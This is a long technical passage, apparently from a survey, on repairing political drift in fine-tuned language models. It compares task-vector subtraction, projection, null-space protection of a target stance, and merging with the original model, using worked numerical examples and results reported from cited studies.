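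Instead of averaging the vectors, the engineer can use singular value decomposition. The engineer makes the vectors the columns of a matrix, and the decomposition returns perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the columns' total squared length each accounts for. The engineer can keep the first direction as a single ideology vector, or the first few to allow for several kinds of ideology. These directions have no natural sign or length, so the engineer has to add each one to the original model to see which way it moves the answers.

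The leading directions may have nothing to do with politics. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined more than 1,200 models, including about 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B. Models of the same architecture varied mostly along a few common directions, even when trained on unrelated data. The first direction in a set of right-leaning task vectors might therefore reflect what fine-tuning usually does to that architecture. Using the left-right contrasts dⱼ as columns should cancel much of this shared effect. Running the same decomposition on non-political fine-tunes would show whether the leading direction appears there too.

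The estimate has to exclude the target issue, because any vector trained on that issue contains the target stance. If an engineer averages task vectors for six issues, including the one they want to repair, subtracting that average at full strength removes a sixth of the target's own weight change, including a sixth of the part that produces the stance. With singular directions the loss could be larger, because the first direction tends to align with the longest vectors, and a heavily trained target issue may have the longest.

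The engineer should also leave out issues that the target stance partly implies. For example, a dataset on background checks will contain arguments about who may own a gun. Partisan posts and speeches about other subjects also mention guns in passing, so the engineer would need keyword filters and a manual check.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't keep the gun stance out of v completely. Training a model on right-leaning economics data can shift its answers on guns even if none of the data is about guns, and an ideology vector built from that training would include the shift. Leaving out the target topic removes from v what the model learned directly about guns, but not the effect of the ideology on its gun answers.

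The extra copies should also use the same training method as the model under repair. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compared the weight changes from several methods by measuring the angles between their ten leading directions in each matrix. Between ordinary fine-tuning and its closest variant, the best-matched directions were typically 7 degrees apart and the worst-matched 36 degrees. Between ordinary fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the angles were typically 55 and 90 degrees. PoliTune used DPO to train its left- and right-leaning models, so a vector taken from them might barely overlap with the drift in a model trained on plain question-and-answer examples.

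### Filtering noise by sign agreement

A vector also depends on training settings such as the learning rate. Kim, Han and Choe (2024), in *NegMerge*, found that changing these settings could alter how much a CLIP image model forgot after negation by up to 15 percentage points. Their remedy is to train 10 to 30 copies on the same data with different settings and keep only the weights that moved in the same direction every time. With n task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, the filtered vector is

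v = (1/n) Σ τₖ ⊙ m

where m is 1 for a weight whose change has the same sign in all n vectors and 0 for any other, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If a weight rose by 0.03, 0.01 and 0.02 in three runs, the filter keeps the average, 0.02. If it rose twice and fell once, the filter sets its entry to zero.

With 30 copies, only about 5% to 10% of the entries survived. Thirty random signs would all agree only about once in 500 million, so the surviving entries reflect something the runs had in common. Kim and colleagues tested whether these entries were the useful ones by trying to make CLIP forget how to recognise car models. Its accuracy fell from 59.6% to 31.7% when they negated the plain average of the vectors. Using only the entries with consistent signs lowered it to 27.4%, while using only the conflicting ones left it at 40.2%. Accuracy on ImageNet, which they wanted to preserve,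 was about 60% in all three cases.

The filter did modestly better than simpler methods. Across eight tasks, average accuracy after forgetting (lower is better) was 20.8% with the filter, 22.5% with a plain average and 23.6% with the best single vector. Kim and colleagues expect the filter to work on language models too, but they tested it only on image models.

For an ideology vector, the filter could compare left-right contrasts trained with different settings, or contrasts on different issues. Requiring agreement across issues would be stricter, since it would remove entries specific to taxes or schools. But the filter can't remove a consistent error. If every right-leaning dataset has an angrier tone than its left-leaning partner, the weights for anger will agree in sign and the filter will keep them.

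With LoRA adapters, the engineer must apply the filter to the product BA, because the signs in B and A are arbitrary. The filtered product usually no longer fits in a small adapter.

### Finding a direction in activations

Another approach starts from a model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 per layer for each word or word fragment. Researchers record the activations for left- and right-leaning statements and look for a direction, u, that separates the two. This requires labelled text but no fine-tuning.

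Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, compared three ways to find one:

- The difference of means is the average activation for right-leaning statements minus the average for left-leaning ones.
- The principal-component method takes the direction along which the differences between paired statements vary most.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the label, and u is its list of weights.

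Across eight open models, the probes classified new statements with average accuracies of 92% to 96%. The difference of means scored 64% to 92%, and the principal component scored 50% to 84%. Guessing would give 50%.

A direction in activations is not a direction in weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, u has 4,096 entries and v has about eight billion. To get from one to the other, an engineer can use a method that *WAQS* (2026) describes for removing behaviours such as refusal, which projects a direction out of every matrix that writes to the model's main stream of activations. If u has length 1, the part of a matrix W that writes along it is uuᵀW. Removing that from the whole model would also remove political information the original model had. For a repair, it makes more sense to take only the part of the fine-tuning that writes along u:

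v = uuᵀτ, calculated separately for each matrix

The target stance is harder to protect here because this v comes from the task vector itself. The engineer can leave guns out of the statements used to find u, but if the weight changes behind the new stance on gun ownership also write along u, v will contain them.

Any such conversion also assumes that changing weights has the same effect as shifting activations. Suppose a matrix W receives an activation h. Adding Δh to the activation changes the output by WΔh, while changing the matrix by ΔW changes it by (ΔW)h. The two match only if

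(ΔW)h = WΔh

for every h the model meets. Activation edits usually add the same Δh each time, but the effect of a weight change depends on h, so the match can't be exact on every input.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares weight edits with activation edits in the feed-forward blocks of models such as Llama. For small changes, the formulas for the two kinds of edit differ by one term, which comes from changing the block's last matrix. No shift applied before the block can reproduce that term. Trained activation edits placed after the block came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average. Those edits were trained for each task and could vary with the input, so the result doesn't show that a fixed political direction would convert accurately between the two kinds of edit.

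*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides direct evidence that the same behaviour can change through different weights. It describes writing a direction from activations into a model's weights and then fine-tuning the model. The behaviour sometimes returned most of the way to normal, but fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%. A direction that controls political answers may therefore miss most of the weight change that caused the drift.

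### One axis or several

These estimates produce one vector if a model represents ideology as a single left-right scale, and several if it doesn't. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained linear probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and found one direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that separates the two American parties well. At layer 18 of 32, the probe reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that a random Republican tweet scored further right than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time.

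The direction also affected what the model wrote. Pushing the activations right made Llama complete "Medicare for All would" with a warning of a nightmare for taxpayers, while pushing them left produced a passage about coverage for every American. The pushes even changed the model's suggestions for the best places in the US to move to, which were Austin and Portland after a push to the left and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. A single vector could plausibly capture drift that affects both policy and other topics.

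Removing the direction worked less well. It produced a neutral description of Bernie Sanders, but the completion about Medicare for All still sounded conservative and the one about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only the strongest. The difference of means supports this, with an AUC of only 0.715 at the same layer.

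A high AUC doesn't show that ideology lies along a single direction, because a probe trained on two labels always returns one direction. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes a similar problem in legislatures, where a single dimension can fit the votes well when parties are strongly polarised, even if legislators disagree along several. Tam's labels were party membership, so the direction may describe differences between the parties in Congress better than it describes the drift in one model's opinions.

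Hu and colleagues divided politics into four dimensions instead of using party labels: economic (equality or markets), diplomatic (global or national), civil (liberty or authority) and social (progress or tradition). They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements about 970 news headlines, and found separate directions for the four dimensions.

In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the directions for economic equality, a left-leaning idea, and civil authority, a right-leaning one, had a correlation of 0.85, so a single left-right direction found there would mix the two together. By layer 28 the correlation was −0.17. If the model had one left-right scale, the correlation should be near −1, so even the layer 28 figure suggests that the two ideas lie on largely separate dimensions.

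The early result deserves less weight because Tam used probes and found partisan information still forming in layers 5 to 13 of a similar model, and because the high correlation could be partly due to wording. A more practical test used statements from political questionnaires, which differed from the training data. Probes trained on a single left-right axis became less accurate on these statements, while probes trained on separate dimensions stayed accurate.

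Other studies are consistent with ideology lying on several related scales. In *Ideology as a Problem* (2026), left, centre and right statements fell in order along one main direction within each of two policy areas, globalisation and the economy. Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that directions based on legislators' ideology scores carried over well to detecting political bias but less well to simulating votes. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) describes computing a separate direction for each ideological axis and each layer.

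Separate vectors would clearly help an engineer repair a model that is meant to oppose gun limits. Hu and colleagues place guns in the civil dimension, with abortion, voting rights and free speech. The engineer could subtract the economic, diplomatic and social vectors at full strength and subtract less of the civil vector, which is most likely to contain the gun stance. With a single vector, the engineer couldn't adjust the dimensions separately. However, separate vectors require more training data and give noisier estimates, and subtracting less of the civil vector would leave some drift on issues such as abortion.

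These studies examined how models represent political text, so they can't show how many dimensions the weight changes have. The engineer can estimate that number from the left-right contrasts dⱼ. If one singular direction accounts for most of their combined size and doesn't appear in non-political fine-tunes, a single vector is probably enough. If it takes three or four directions, the engineer needs several vectors, and making them perpendicular before subtracting avoids removing any overlap twice.

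However many directions the engineer uses, they should be estimated on the original model, not a related one. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam took the direction from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and applied it to the base version, which Meta hadn't trained to follow instructions. Scores on 84 prompts covered a range more than four times as wide in the base model as in the Instruct model. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, because that would require a new probe trained on that model's own activations. Even in the Instruct model, neutral answers clustered on the Republican side of zero, so a score of zero on such an axis doesn't mark the political centre.

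## Subtracting the ideology component or projecting it out

Once an engineer has an ideology vector v, there are two ways to take it out of the fine-tuned model. Subtraction removes a chosen multiple of it:

θ_new = θ₀ + τ − βv

Projection removes exactly the part of the task vector that lies along v:

θ_new = θ₀ + τ − [(τ · v) / (v · v)] v

The dot product τ · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Projection subtracts v from τ at the strength β = (τ · v) / (v · v), which leaves a weight change perpendicular to v. The engineer calculates this β from the weights alone, and rescaling v or flipping its sign doesn't change the result. With ordinary subtraction, the engineer has to find β by trying several values and testing the model's answers.

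Both edits also work one weight matrix at a time. If τₗ and vₗ are the parts of the two vectors that belong to matrix l, the repaired weight change in that matrix is

τₗ − βₗvₗ (subtraction)

τₗ − [(τₗ · vₗ) / (vₗ · vₗ)] vₗ (projection)

Using one coefficient for the whole model assumes that v has the right proportions across layers. If the copies used to make v learned their ideology mostly in the middle layers and the fine-tuned model did so mostly in the late ones, a single coefficient will be too large in the middle layers and too small in the late ones. Using a separate coefficient for each of the 224 weight matrices in Llama 3.1 8B's layers adjusts for this, but each coefficient is then computed from far fewer weights, so chance overlaps matter more. In a matrix where the overlap is negative, projection adds some of v instead of removing it.

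Subtraction and projection both assume that v points the same way as the drift. Projection also assumes that nothing else in τ overlaps with v. The weight change that teaches the target stance is the most likely to violate this assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose a weight change has two parts, a general partisan part g and an issue-specific part s, written (g, s). The stance on the target issue moves by g + s, and the stance on every other issue moves by g. If fine-tuning produces the change (2, 3), the target stance moves by 5 and the others move by 2.

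A clean ideology vector is (1, 0). Projecting it out of the fine-tuning update (2, 3) leaves (0, 3). The other issues return to where they started, but the gun stance keeps only 3 of its original 5 units of movement, so retention is 60%. The missing 40% came from the model's general lean. Subtracting at half that strength is a compromise that retains 80% of the movement and leaves half of the drift.

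Multiplying what is left by 5/3 gives (0, 5), which restores the full stance with no drift. This works because the example is linear. In a real model, scaling up the remaining weight change would also scale up any drift that v missed, random variation between runs, and side effects of the training data's tone and format.

Now suppose some arguments about guns got into the partisan text used to make the ideology vector and contaminated it, so that v is (1, 0.5). Subtraction at strength 2 still removes all the drift, leaving (0, 2), but lowers retention to 40%. Projection does much worse. Its strength is (2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.25) = 2.8, which leaves (−0.8, 1.6), so the target has moved by only 0.8 and the other issues now lean the opposite way.

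| Repair | Weight change left | Target moves | Other issues move | Retention | Residual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Clean v, subtraction at 1 | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| Clean v, projection | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Clean v, projection, then × 5/3 | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Contaminated v, subtraction at 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 | 40% | 0% |
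| Contaminated v, projection | (−0.8, 1.6) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 16% | 40% |

Projection overcorrects here because it counts the overlap between v and the gun-specific part as ideology. To remove that overlap, it subtracts more of v, which pushes the model's general lean past zero. Shirafuji and colleagues saw some merged models overshoot into anti-stereotypical answers, though not necessarily for this reason. Rescaling to restore the target from 0.8 to 5 would make the problem worse, because the required factor of 6.25 would move the other issues by −5, two and a half times the size of the original drift.

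For this task vector, slight contamination of v is enough to make projection overcorrect. With v = (1, 0.1), projection leaves the other issues at about −0.3 and retention at 50%. It overcorrects whenever the second entry of v is between 0 and 1.5.

Noise in v makes projection remove too little of the drift. If the cosine of the angle between v and the true ideological direction is ρ, and the rest of v is random and unrelated to τ, projection removes only ρ² of the drift, which is 25% when ρ is 0.5 and 9% when ρ is 0.3. Raising the strength enough to remove all the drift when ρ is 0.3 would add a random weight change about three times as long as the drift.

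An engineer can use these two errors to check v by raising β from zero until the answers on non-target issues return to the original model's level, then comparing that β with the one projection would have used. v probably overlaps with the target stance if the tested β is clearly lower, and is probably noisy if it is clearly higher. Projection without testing would reveal neither fault. A real vector may have both, and they can partly hide each other in this comparison.

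High strengths can also damage unrelated abilities. *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, a 2026 paper on suppressing traits such as malice and a tendency to hallucinate, compares several ways of making the vector to subtract. One method based on fine-tuned copies suppressed both traits in a Qwen model slightly better than the alternatives, but it could lower the score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, to as low as 0.30. Vectors found without fine-tuning kept that score within about one point of the unedited model's in five of six settings.

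Even a perfect ideology vector can't help much if the stance is mostly general ideology. If fine-tuning had given (4, 1), where the first number is the ideology component, the target would still move by 5, but projecting out ideology cleanly would leave (0, 1), or only 20% of the stance. Restoring the full stance would require multiplying that remainder by five.

The economics experiments by Graham and colleagues look more like this case than the first one. Right-leaning training moved GPT-4.1 by 0.23 on economics and 0.19 on other issues. If the two-part model held there, only 0.04 of the 0.23 would be specific to economics. As a rough estimate, clean projection would then keep about 17% of the stance after right-leaning training and about 35% after left-leaning training.

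### Why to project from the weight change

Both formulas edit τ and leave the original weights θ₀ unchanged. Removing the ideological direction from the full weights, θ₀ + τ, would also remove θ₀'s component along that direction.

Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026) give an example with a single column of weights in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*. The original column is (1, 2), and damage adds (3, 0), giving (4, 2). Subtracting the damage returns (1, 2). Projecting out the column's entire horizontal component returns (0, 2), losing the 1 that was there before the damage. Projecting it out of the change alone returns (1, 2), because all of (3, 0) is horizontal.

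A language model uses political directions for more than its own opinions. It may need them to summarise what conservatives believe, recognise a slanted article or write a speech for a character. Projecting these directions out of the full weights could damage these abilities. It would also remove any lean the original model had, although the repair is meant to restore the original answers, not move them to the political centre.

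Bolla and colleagues projected from the full weights in their experiments because their repair procedures had no access to the originals. They damaged five small language models by adding a strong unwanted direction to 64 columns in each of two layers. They then estimated the direction from the damaged model and removed it:

W_new = W − αUUᵀWM

The columns of U are the estimated directions, M selects which columns of W to edit, and α is the strength of the edit. This edit is broader than removing one fixed vector v because, at full strength, it removes the selected columns' entire component along the directions in U.

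The edit often restored the model's behaviour. SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, completed 75.0% of simple sentences about opposites correctly before the damage and 2.1% after it. Projection raised accuracy to 74.5%. The same method was unreliable on Qwen2.5, where accuracy was 77% before the damage and averaged 54% after the edit, with wide variation across three runs. On Pythia, another small model, using a direction estimated only from the weights left accuracy at zero, even though the procedure had picked the right layers.

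A test can also miss the damage altogether. When the researchers damaged BERT, its accuracy barely changed on one set of questions but fell from 53% to 13% on questions with different wording. Projection brought the lower score back up to 45%. An engineer who checked a political repair only on familiar phrasings could miss similar damage.

These faults were artificial, strong and confined to a few directions in two layers. Political drift is probably weaker and more spread out, so it should be harder to find. But anyone who has the original weights can at least avoid the loss in the (1, 2) example. Projecting from the full weights makes sense only when the original model is unavailable.

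### Earlier ways to remove only the unwanted part

The contamination problem predates the work on political drift. An adapter trained to give false answers also learns to write fluent, relevant text, so subtracting the whole adapter can make the model's text less fluent and less relevant. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed extraction before subtraction, which tries to separate the tendency to give false answers from the ability to write fluently, so that only the former is subtracted.

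One method trains two LoRA adapters for LLaMA-7B, one on ordinary instructions and the other on untruthful answers to the same instructions. It then compares the two weight changes row by row. Let a be a row from the ordinary adapter and b the matching row from the untruthful one, and let â and b̂ be those rows scaled to length 1. The method treats the direction â + b̂, halfway between the two, as general ability. It removes the part of b along that direction and subtracts the rest from a.

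The rest is ½|b|(b̂ − â), where |b| is the length of b. At strength β the repaired row is therefore

a + ½β|b|(â − b̂)

So the method strengthens the ordinary adapter as it subtracts the untruthful one, which may partly explain why the text stays fluent. In a political repair, a would come from the task vector, and strengthening it would also strengthen the drift. If we treat the worked example as a single row, with a = (2, 3) and b = (1, 0), subtracting at strength 1 leaves about (1.8, 3.4), so most of the drift remains. Removing all the drift takes a strength of about 9 and leaves (0, 6.7), a stronger stance than the training instilled, so the engineer would then have to scale the result down.

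The gains in truthfulness were small. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the ordinary adapter chose the true answer 33.3% of the time. Plain subtraction at its best strength raised this to 33.5%, and extraction before subtraction raised it to 36.0%. With a second instruction dataset, the two methods scored nearly the same. Toxicity improved more clearly, with the share of toxic responses falling from 12.5% to 10.0% with plain subtraction and to 6.0% with extraction.

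The main advantage of extraction over plain subtraction was stability. Above a strength of 0.6, plain subtraction made the model repeat itself. Asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, it chose the tortoise and then kept repeating how slowly tortoises move. With extraction, the answers stayed coherent at much higher strengths. General abilities were about the same under both methods, though after extraction reasoning was slightly weaker and instruction following was better.

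In *Ethos*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate unwanted knowledge from general knowledge before subtracting it. They first fine-tuned a model on harmless text similar to the harmful text, such as non-toxic comments from the same website. They then expressed the toxic task vector in the singular directions of the resulting weights and discarded the small entries, which they took to represent general knowledge. They subtracted the filtered vector from the model fine-tuned on the harmless text.

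On OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 15.5% to zero, while perplexity rose only from 12.5 to 12.6. Plain negation lowered toxicity to 1.0% but raised perplexity by a third, to 16.6.

Most of that advantage came from the harmless text, not the filter. Without the filter, the method reached 1.0% toxicity with a perplexity of 12.7. With the filter but without the harmless text, toxicity was 1.5% and perplexity was 16.6, no better than plain negation. When Gao and colleagues tried to make models forget memorised passages, they had no harmless counterpart to train on, and the filter gave no real advantage there either. These results favour matched contrasts, such as training on left and right answers to the same questions, over elaborate ways of splitting one vector.

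Results on social bias were mixed. In one GPT-2 model, *Ethos* lowered the stereotype score for religion from 65.1 to 61.0, where 50 means no bias, and plain negation lowered it to 61.9. For race, plain negation did better, with a score of 59.2 compared with 60.5 for *Ethos*. The rule of keeping large changes would also be risky in a political repair, because the target stance is new to the model too and the changes that produce it may be among the largest.

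Damirchi and colleagues later used other fine-tuned models to decide which part of a vector is general, and got better results on toxicity, though the size of the advantage depended on the test. Plain subtraction hardly changed the ToxiGen score. On RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model continues a prompt with toxic text, plain subtraction lowered toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3, and subtracting only the unique part lowered it to 5.9.

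In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) ran the experiment closest to a political stance. They trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to prefer one value over another in written dilemmas, such as honesty over justice. They then tried to reverse the preference without further training. Negating the whole task vector produced garbage, because the vector also contained the ability to answer in the required format.

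To isolate that skill, they averaged the task vectors of two models trained on opposite preferences about another pair of values. The opposite preferences largely cancel in the average, leaving the shared skill. They projected this average out of the first task vector with the formula at the start of this section. They then reversed what was left and added the skill back at a strength chosen by testing.

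In the larger model, the reversed preference was at least 97% as accurate as one trained directly, except for honesty and justice in Hindi, where the figure was about 85%. In the smaller model, the figure was at least 80%. A projection in weight space can therefore remove a shared component and leave a usable stance. However, the removed component was an answer format, not an ideology, and the models only had to choose between two options.

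The same averaging could help with drift caused by the training data's subject and tone. Half the difference between the task vectors of the right- and left-trained models estimates the ideology, and half their sum estimates the side effects they share. An engineer could project out both, but some of the side effects may be wanted, such as a willingness to give opinions, so it makes sense to test the two removals separately.

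### Protecting the target stance

Removing one weight change can affect behaviour that depends on another, even when the two changes are perpendicular. Every repair so far assumes this doesn't happen. Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs. One change sends the first input to the first output, and another sends it to the second output. Written as lists of four numbers, the changes are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular. But both act on the first input, so removing one changes what the model computes on prompts that rely on the other.

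In *RAIN-Merging*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined two models with 7 billion parameters each, one that reasons at length before answering and one that follows instructions well. The main directions of their task vectors were nearly perpendicular, with similarities below 0.1 in every layer. Even so, when the researchers simply added the instruction vector to the reasoning model, 6.4% of its outputs lacked the marker that ends the reasoning.

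Their remedy limits the edit to directions that protected prompts do not use. A change ΔW to a weight matrix has no effect on an input h if (ΔW)h = 0. The researchers ran the reasoning model on 150 examples and recorded the inputs to each matrix at the markers that open and close the reasoning. If these inputs are the columns of a matrix H, the edit that ignores them is

ΔW_safe = ΔW(I − H(HᵀH)⁺Hᵀ)

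Here I is the identity matrix and ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when some inputs are redundant. The bracket removes the part of any input that lies in the span of H, so ΔW_safe gives zero for every protected input. The directions the bracket leaves unchanged are called the null space.

After this step, every output included the closing marker. The change in the model's word probabilities near the markers, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.12 to 0.0065. Leaving the step out of the full method lowered the average score on reasoning and general tests from 55.6 to 52.4 and did not improve instruction following.

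To protect the target issue in a political repair, the engineer would run the fine-tuned model on varied questions about gun ownership, together with its answers, and record the inputs to each matrix. They would then use these inputs to turn v into v_safe, and subtract βv_safe. The edit has no effect on the protected questions, so the model keeps its whole stance on gun ownership, including the part that came from its general lean, but the edit still removes ideology on tax questions.

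In the worked example, this could keep the target at 5 and return the other issues to 0 without rescaling. The two-part model doesn't allow for that because it assumes removing ideology has the same effect on every prompt.

Huang and colleagues protected only the positions around the markers, so changes elsewhere in the text could still reach those positions through the model's attention. If the engineer instead protects every position in a gun question and its answer, the first layer's output stays the same, and so does the output of every later layer. The model's word probabilities on that exact text would then not change.

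This method can protect only a limited amount of text. Most matrices in Llama 3.1 8B take inputs with 4,096 entries, so protecting 4,096 independent inputs would leave nothing to edit. Two hundred answers of a hundred words each would supply about 20,000 inputs, so the engineer would have to protect only the directions that gun prompts use most. This makes the protection approximate, so they should check the model's stance on gun questions outside the protected set.

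Protecting gun questions can also weaken the edit on tax questions, because the two have a lot in common. Both are in English, ask for an opinion, and concern what government should do. Suppose each topic uses one input direction, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and the ideology vector responds only to the tax direction. Protecting the gun direction then removes 0.6² = 36% of the edit's effect on tax questions, and raising β by a factor of about 1.6 makes up for it. With a cosine of 0.95, the factor is about 10, and an edit that strong could easily damage something else.

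Issues that the target stance partly implies, such as background checks, may also need protecting, but protecting them uses up more of the available directions.

Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, offer a softer form of protection. Their method makes a model forget part of its training data, and it doesn't need a separate vector for what to remove. It relies on the fact that each training step changes a matrix only along the inputs the matrix receives. The part of τ that acts on tax questions therefore lies mostly along the inputs those questions produce. For each matrix, the method finds the change f to subtract by minimising

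‖(τ − f)P_F‖² + μ‖fP_R‖² + γ‖f‖²

P_F projects onto the main input directions of the material to forget, and P_R projects onto those of the material to keep. The three terms penalise leaving unwanted changes in place, disturbing what should stay, and making a large edit. To remove political drift, one would compute P_F from questions on other political issues and P_R from questions on the target issue.

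With one direction of each kind and a cosine of c between them, the method removes 1 / (1 + γ + μc²) times as much as plain projection onto the first direction. If μ is 10 and γ is negligible, it removes 91% as much at a cosine of 0.1 but only 22% as much at 0.6. The method therefore mostly removes directions found only in the unwanted material and leaves shared directions mostly unchanged.

Nearly all the improvement over plain projection came from the term that protects the material the model should keep. Tang and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers that had to forget whole classes, with a preliminary trial on Llama-3.2-3B. The method can't remove material whose inputs have no directions of their own, such as a random selection of training images. Political issues are probably harder to separate than image classes but easier than random selections. Before editing, Tang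 and colleagues calculate how separable the inputs to forget are from the inputs to keep, and an engineer could do the same with questions about guns and taxes.

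## Merging the fine-tuned model with the original

Subtraction and projection both depend on an ideology vector, which takes extra training runs to make and may be inaccurate. Merging needs only the two models the engineer already has. If the original gets a share λ of the average, the merged weights are

λθ₀ + (1 − λ)θ₁ = λθ₀ + (1 − λ)(θ₀ + τ) = θ₀ + (1 − λ)τ

The result is the original model with a weaker dose of the same fine-tuning, exactly as if the engineer had subtracted a fraction λ of the task vector. With a LoRA adapter there is nothing to average, because multiplying BA by 1 − λ has the same effect. (Multiplying both B and A by 1 − λ would shrink the change too much.)

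This formula does not separate the target stance from the drift. If answers changed in proportion to the weights, giving the original model a share of 0.3 would leave 70% of both. Merging therefore helps only if the drift fades faster than the stance as the original model's share increases.

Saturation could make that happen. Suppose a model chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and the log-odds of the right-leaning one (the logarithm of its probability divided by the other's) change in proportion to the weights. Training on guns moves the log-odds from −2 to 6 on a gun question, which is more than enough for the model to pick the right-leaning answer nearly every time. On an income tax question, the log-odds move only from 0 to 1.

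| Share given to the original | Right-leaning answer on guns | Right-leaning answer on tax | Retention | Residual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 67% | 97% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 62% | 87% | 53% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 57% | 55% | 32% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At first, merging mostly removes the surplus on guns, so the advantage disappears when there is no surplus. If training had moved the gun question only from −2 to 1, giving the original model a share of 0.3 would leave 66% of the stance and 73% of the drift. A large surplus may also mean that training went on too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned (2026)* reports that models learned 93% of a narrow task, on average, before broad misbehaviour appeared.

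### Recovering what fine-tuning damaged

Averaging works here because the two models share their starting weights and fine-tuning moves those only a short way. Song and Zheng give a bound for an equal average of two models, whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) can exceed the mean of their two losses by at most

(L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

where L measures how sharply the loss can curve. The shorter the task vector, the less general damage a merge can do. The bound doesn't show which of the model's opinions will fade first.

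Merging a fine-tuned model with the original was first used to repair image models. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) wanted to fine-tune CLIP on one collection of images without making it worse on similar images from elsewhere. On six tests with changed conditions, such as satellite photographs from other regions, an equal average of the original and fine-tuned weights scored 1.7 to 23.2 percentage points higher than the fine-tuned model. Accuracy on the kind of images used in fine-tuning fell by at most 0.3 points.

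Training a language model on human feedback can make it lose abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF (2023)* found that, for the same benefit from this training, averaging the weights from before and after it preserved those abilities better than penalising the model during training for departing from its earlier output. *Model Merging (2026)* describes this kind of merge as common but less systematically studied than other uses of merging.

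Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested merging on three chat models. They trained LoRA adapters on harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, coding and software tool use. This training often made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests. They then merged each fine-tuned model with its original, choosing how much weight to give each by task performance alone.

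Merging succeeded most clearly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct after medical training. The original model complied with none of the harmful requests in the AdvBench test, the fine-tuned model with 30.1%, and the merged model with 0.3%. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining the training itself, left compliance above 22%. The table gives compliance on a second set of 330 harmful requests and shows what fractions of the task improvement and the added compliance remained after merging.

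| Model and training | Original | Fine-tuned | Merged | Task improvement kept | Added compliance remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 1.2% | 38.9% | 4.1% | 106% | 8% |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 1.2% | 12.4% | 6.4% | 121% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 9.1% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 102% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 9.1% | 12.4% | 11.1% | 94% | 61% |

In all four cases, merging reduced the side effect faster than the skill, and in three the merged model did the task better than the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had also damaged Llama's instruction following, and merging restored it close to its original level.

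Merging to remove political drift would probably be harder, because two political issues have more in common than medical advice and refusing harmful requests do. Refusal is also close to a yes-or-no decision that the original model makes firmly, so moving the weights slightly back towards the original may be enough to restore it. The original model's answer on income tax may be much less firm.

### Which model to merge with

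Most chat models also have an earlier pretrained version, from before their instruction training. An engineer could merge with that model by mistake, or because it is easier to find. If θ_P is its weights and ι is the change made by instruction training, the result is

θ_P + (1 − λ)(ι + τ)

This merge weakens the instruction training by the same factor as the political fine-tuning.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a merge in chat models with no political fine-tuning. The benefit was better calibration, meaning that a model's confidence more closely matched how often its answers were right. The table gives results for Gemma-3-12B. Higher is better in every column except calibration error.

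| Share given to the pretrained model | Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | Calibration error | Instruction following (IFEval) | Avoiding toxic text (ToxiGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |
| 0.1 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 1 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |

An equal merge of the fine-tuned and pretrained models scored higher than either on MMLU-Pro and halved the calibration error, but it lost almost 30 points on instruction following. Giving the pretrained model a share of only 0.1 moved the ToxiGen score about two thirds of the way down to that model's score and lowered the IFEval score by less than one point. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the same share lowered the IFEval score from 73.0 to 39.2.

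Behaviours that come from a single weight change can fade at very different rates. Removing political drift by merging relies on this difference, but in Gemma a behaviour the developer wanted to keep faded first.

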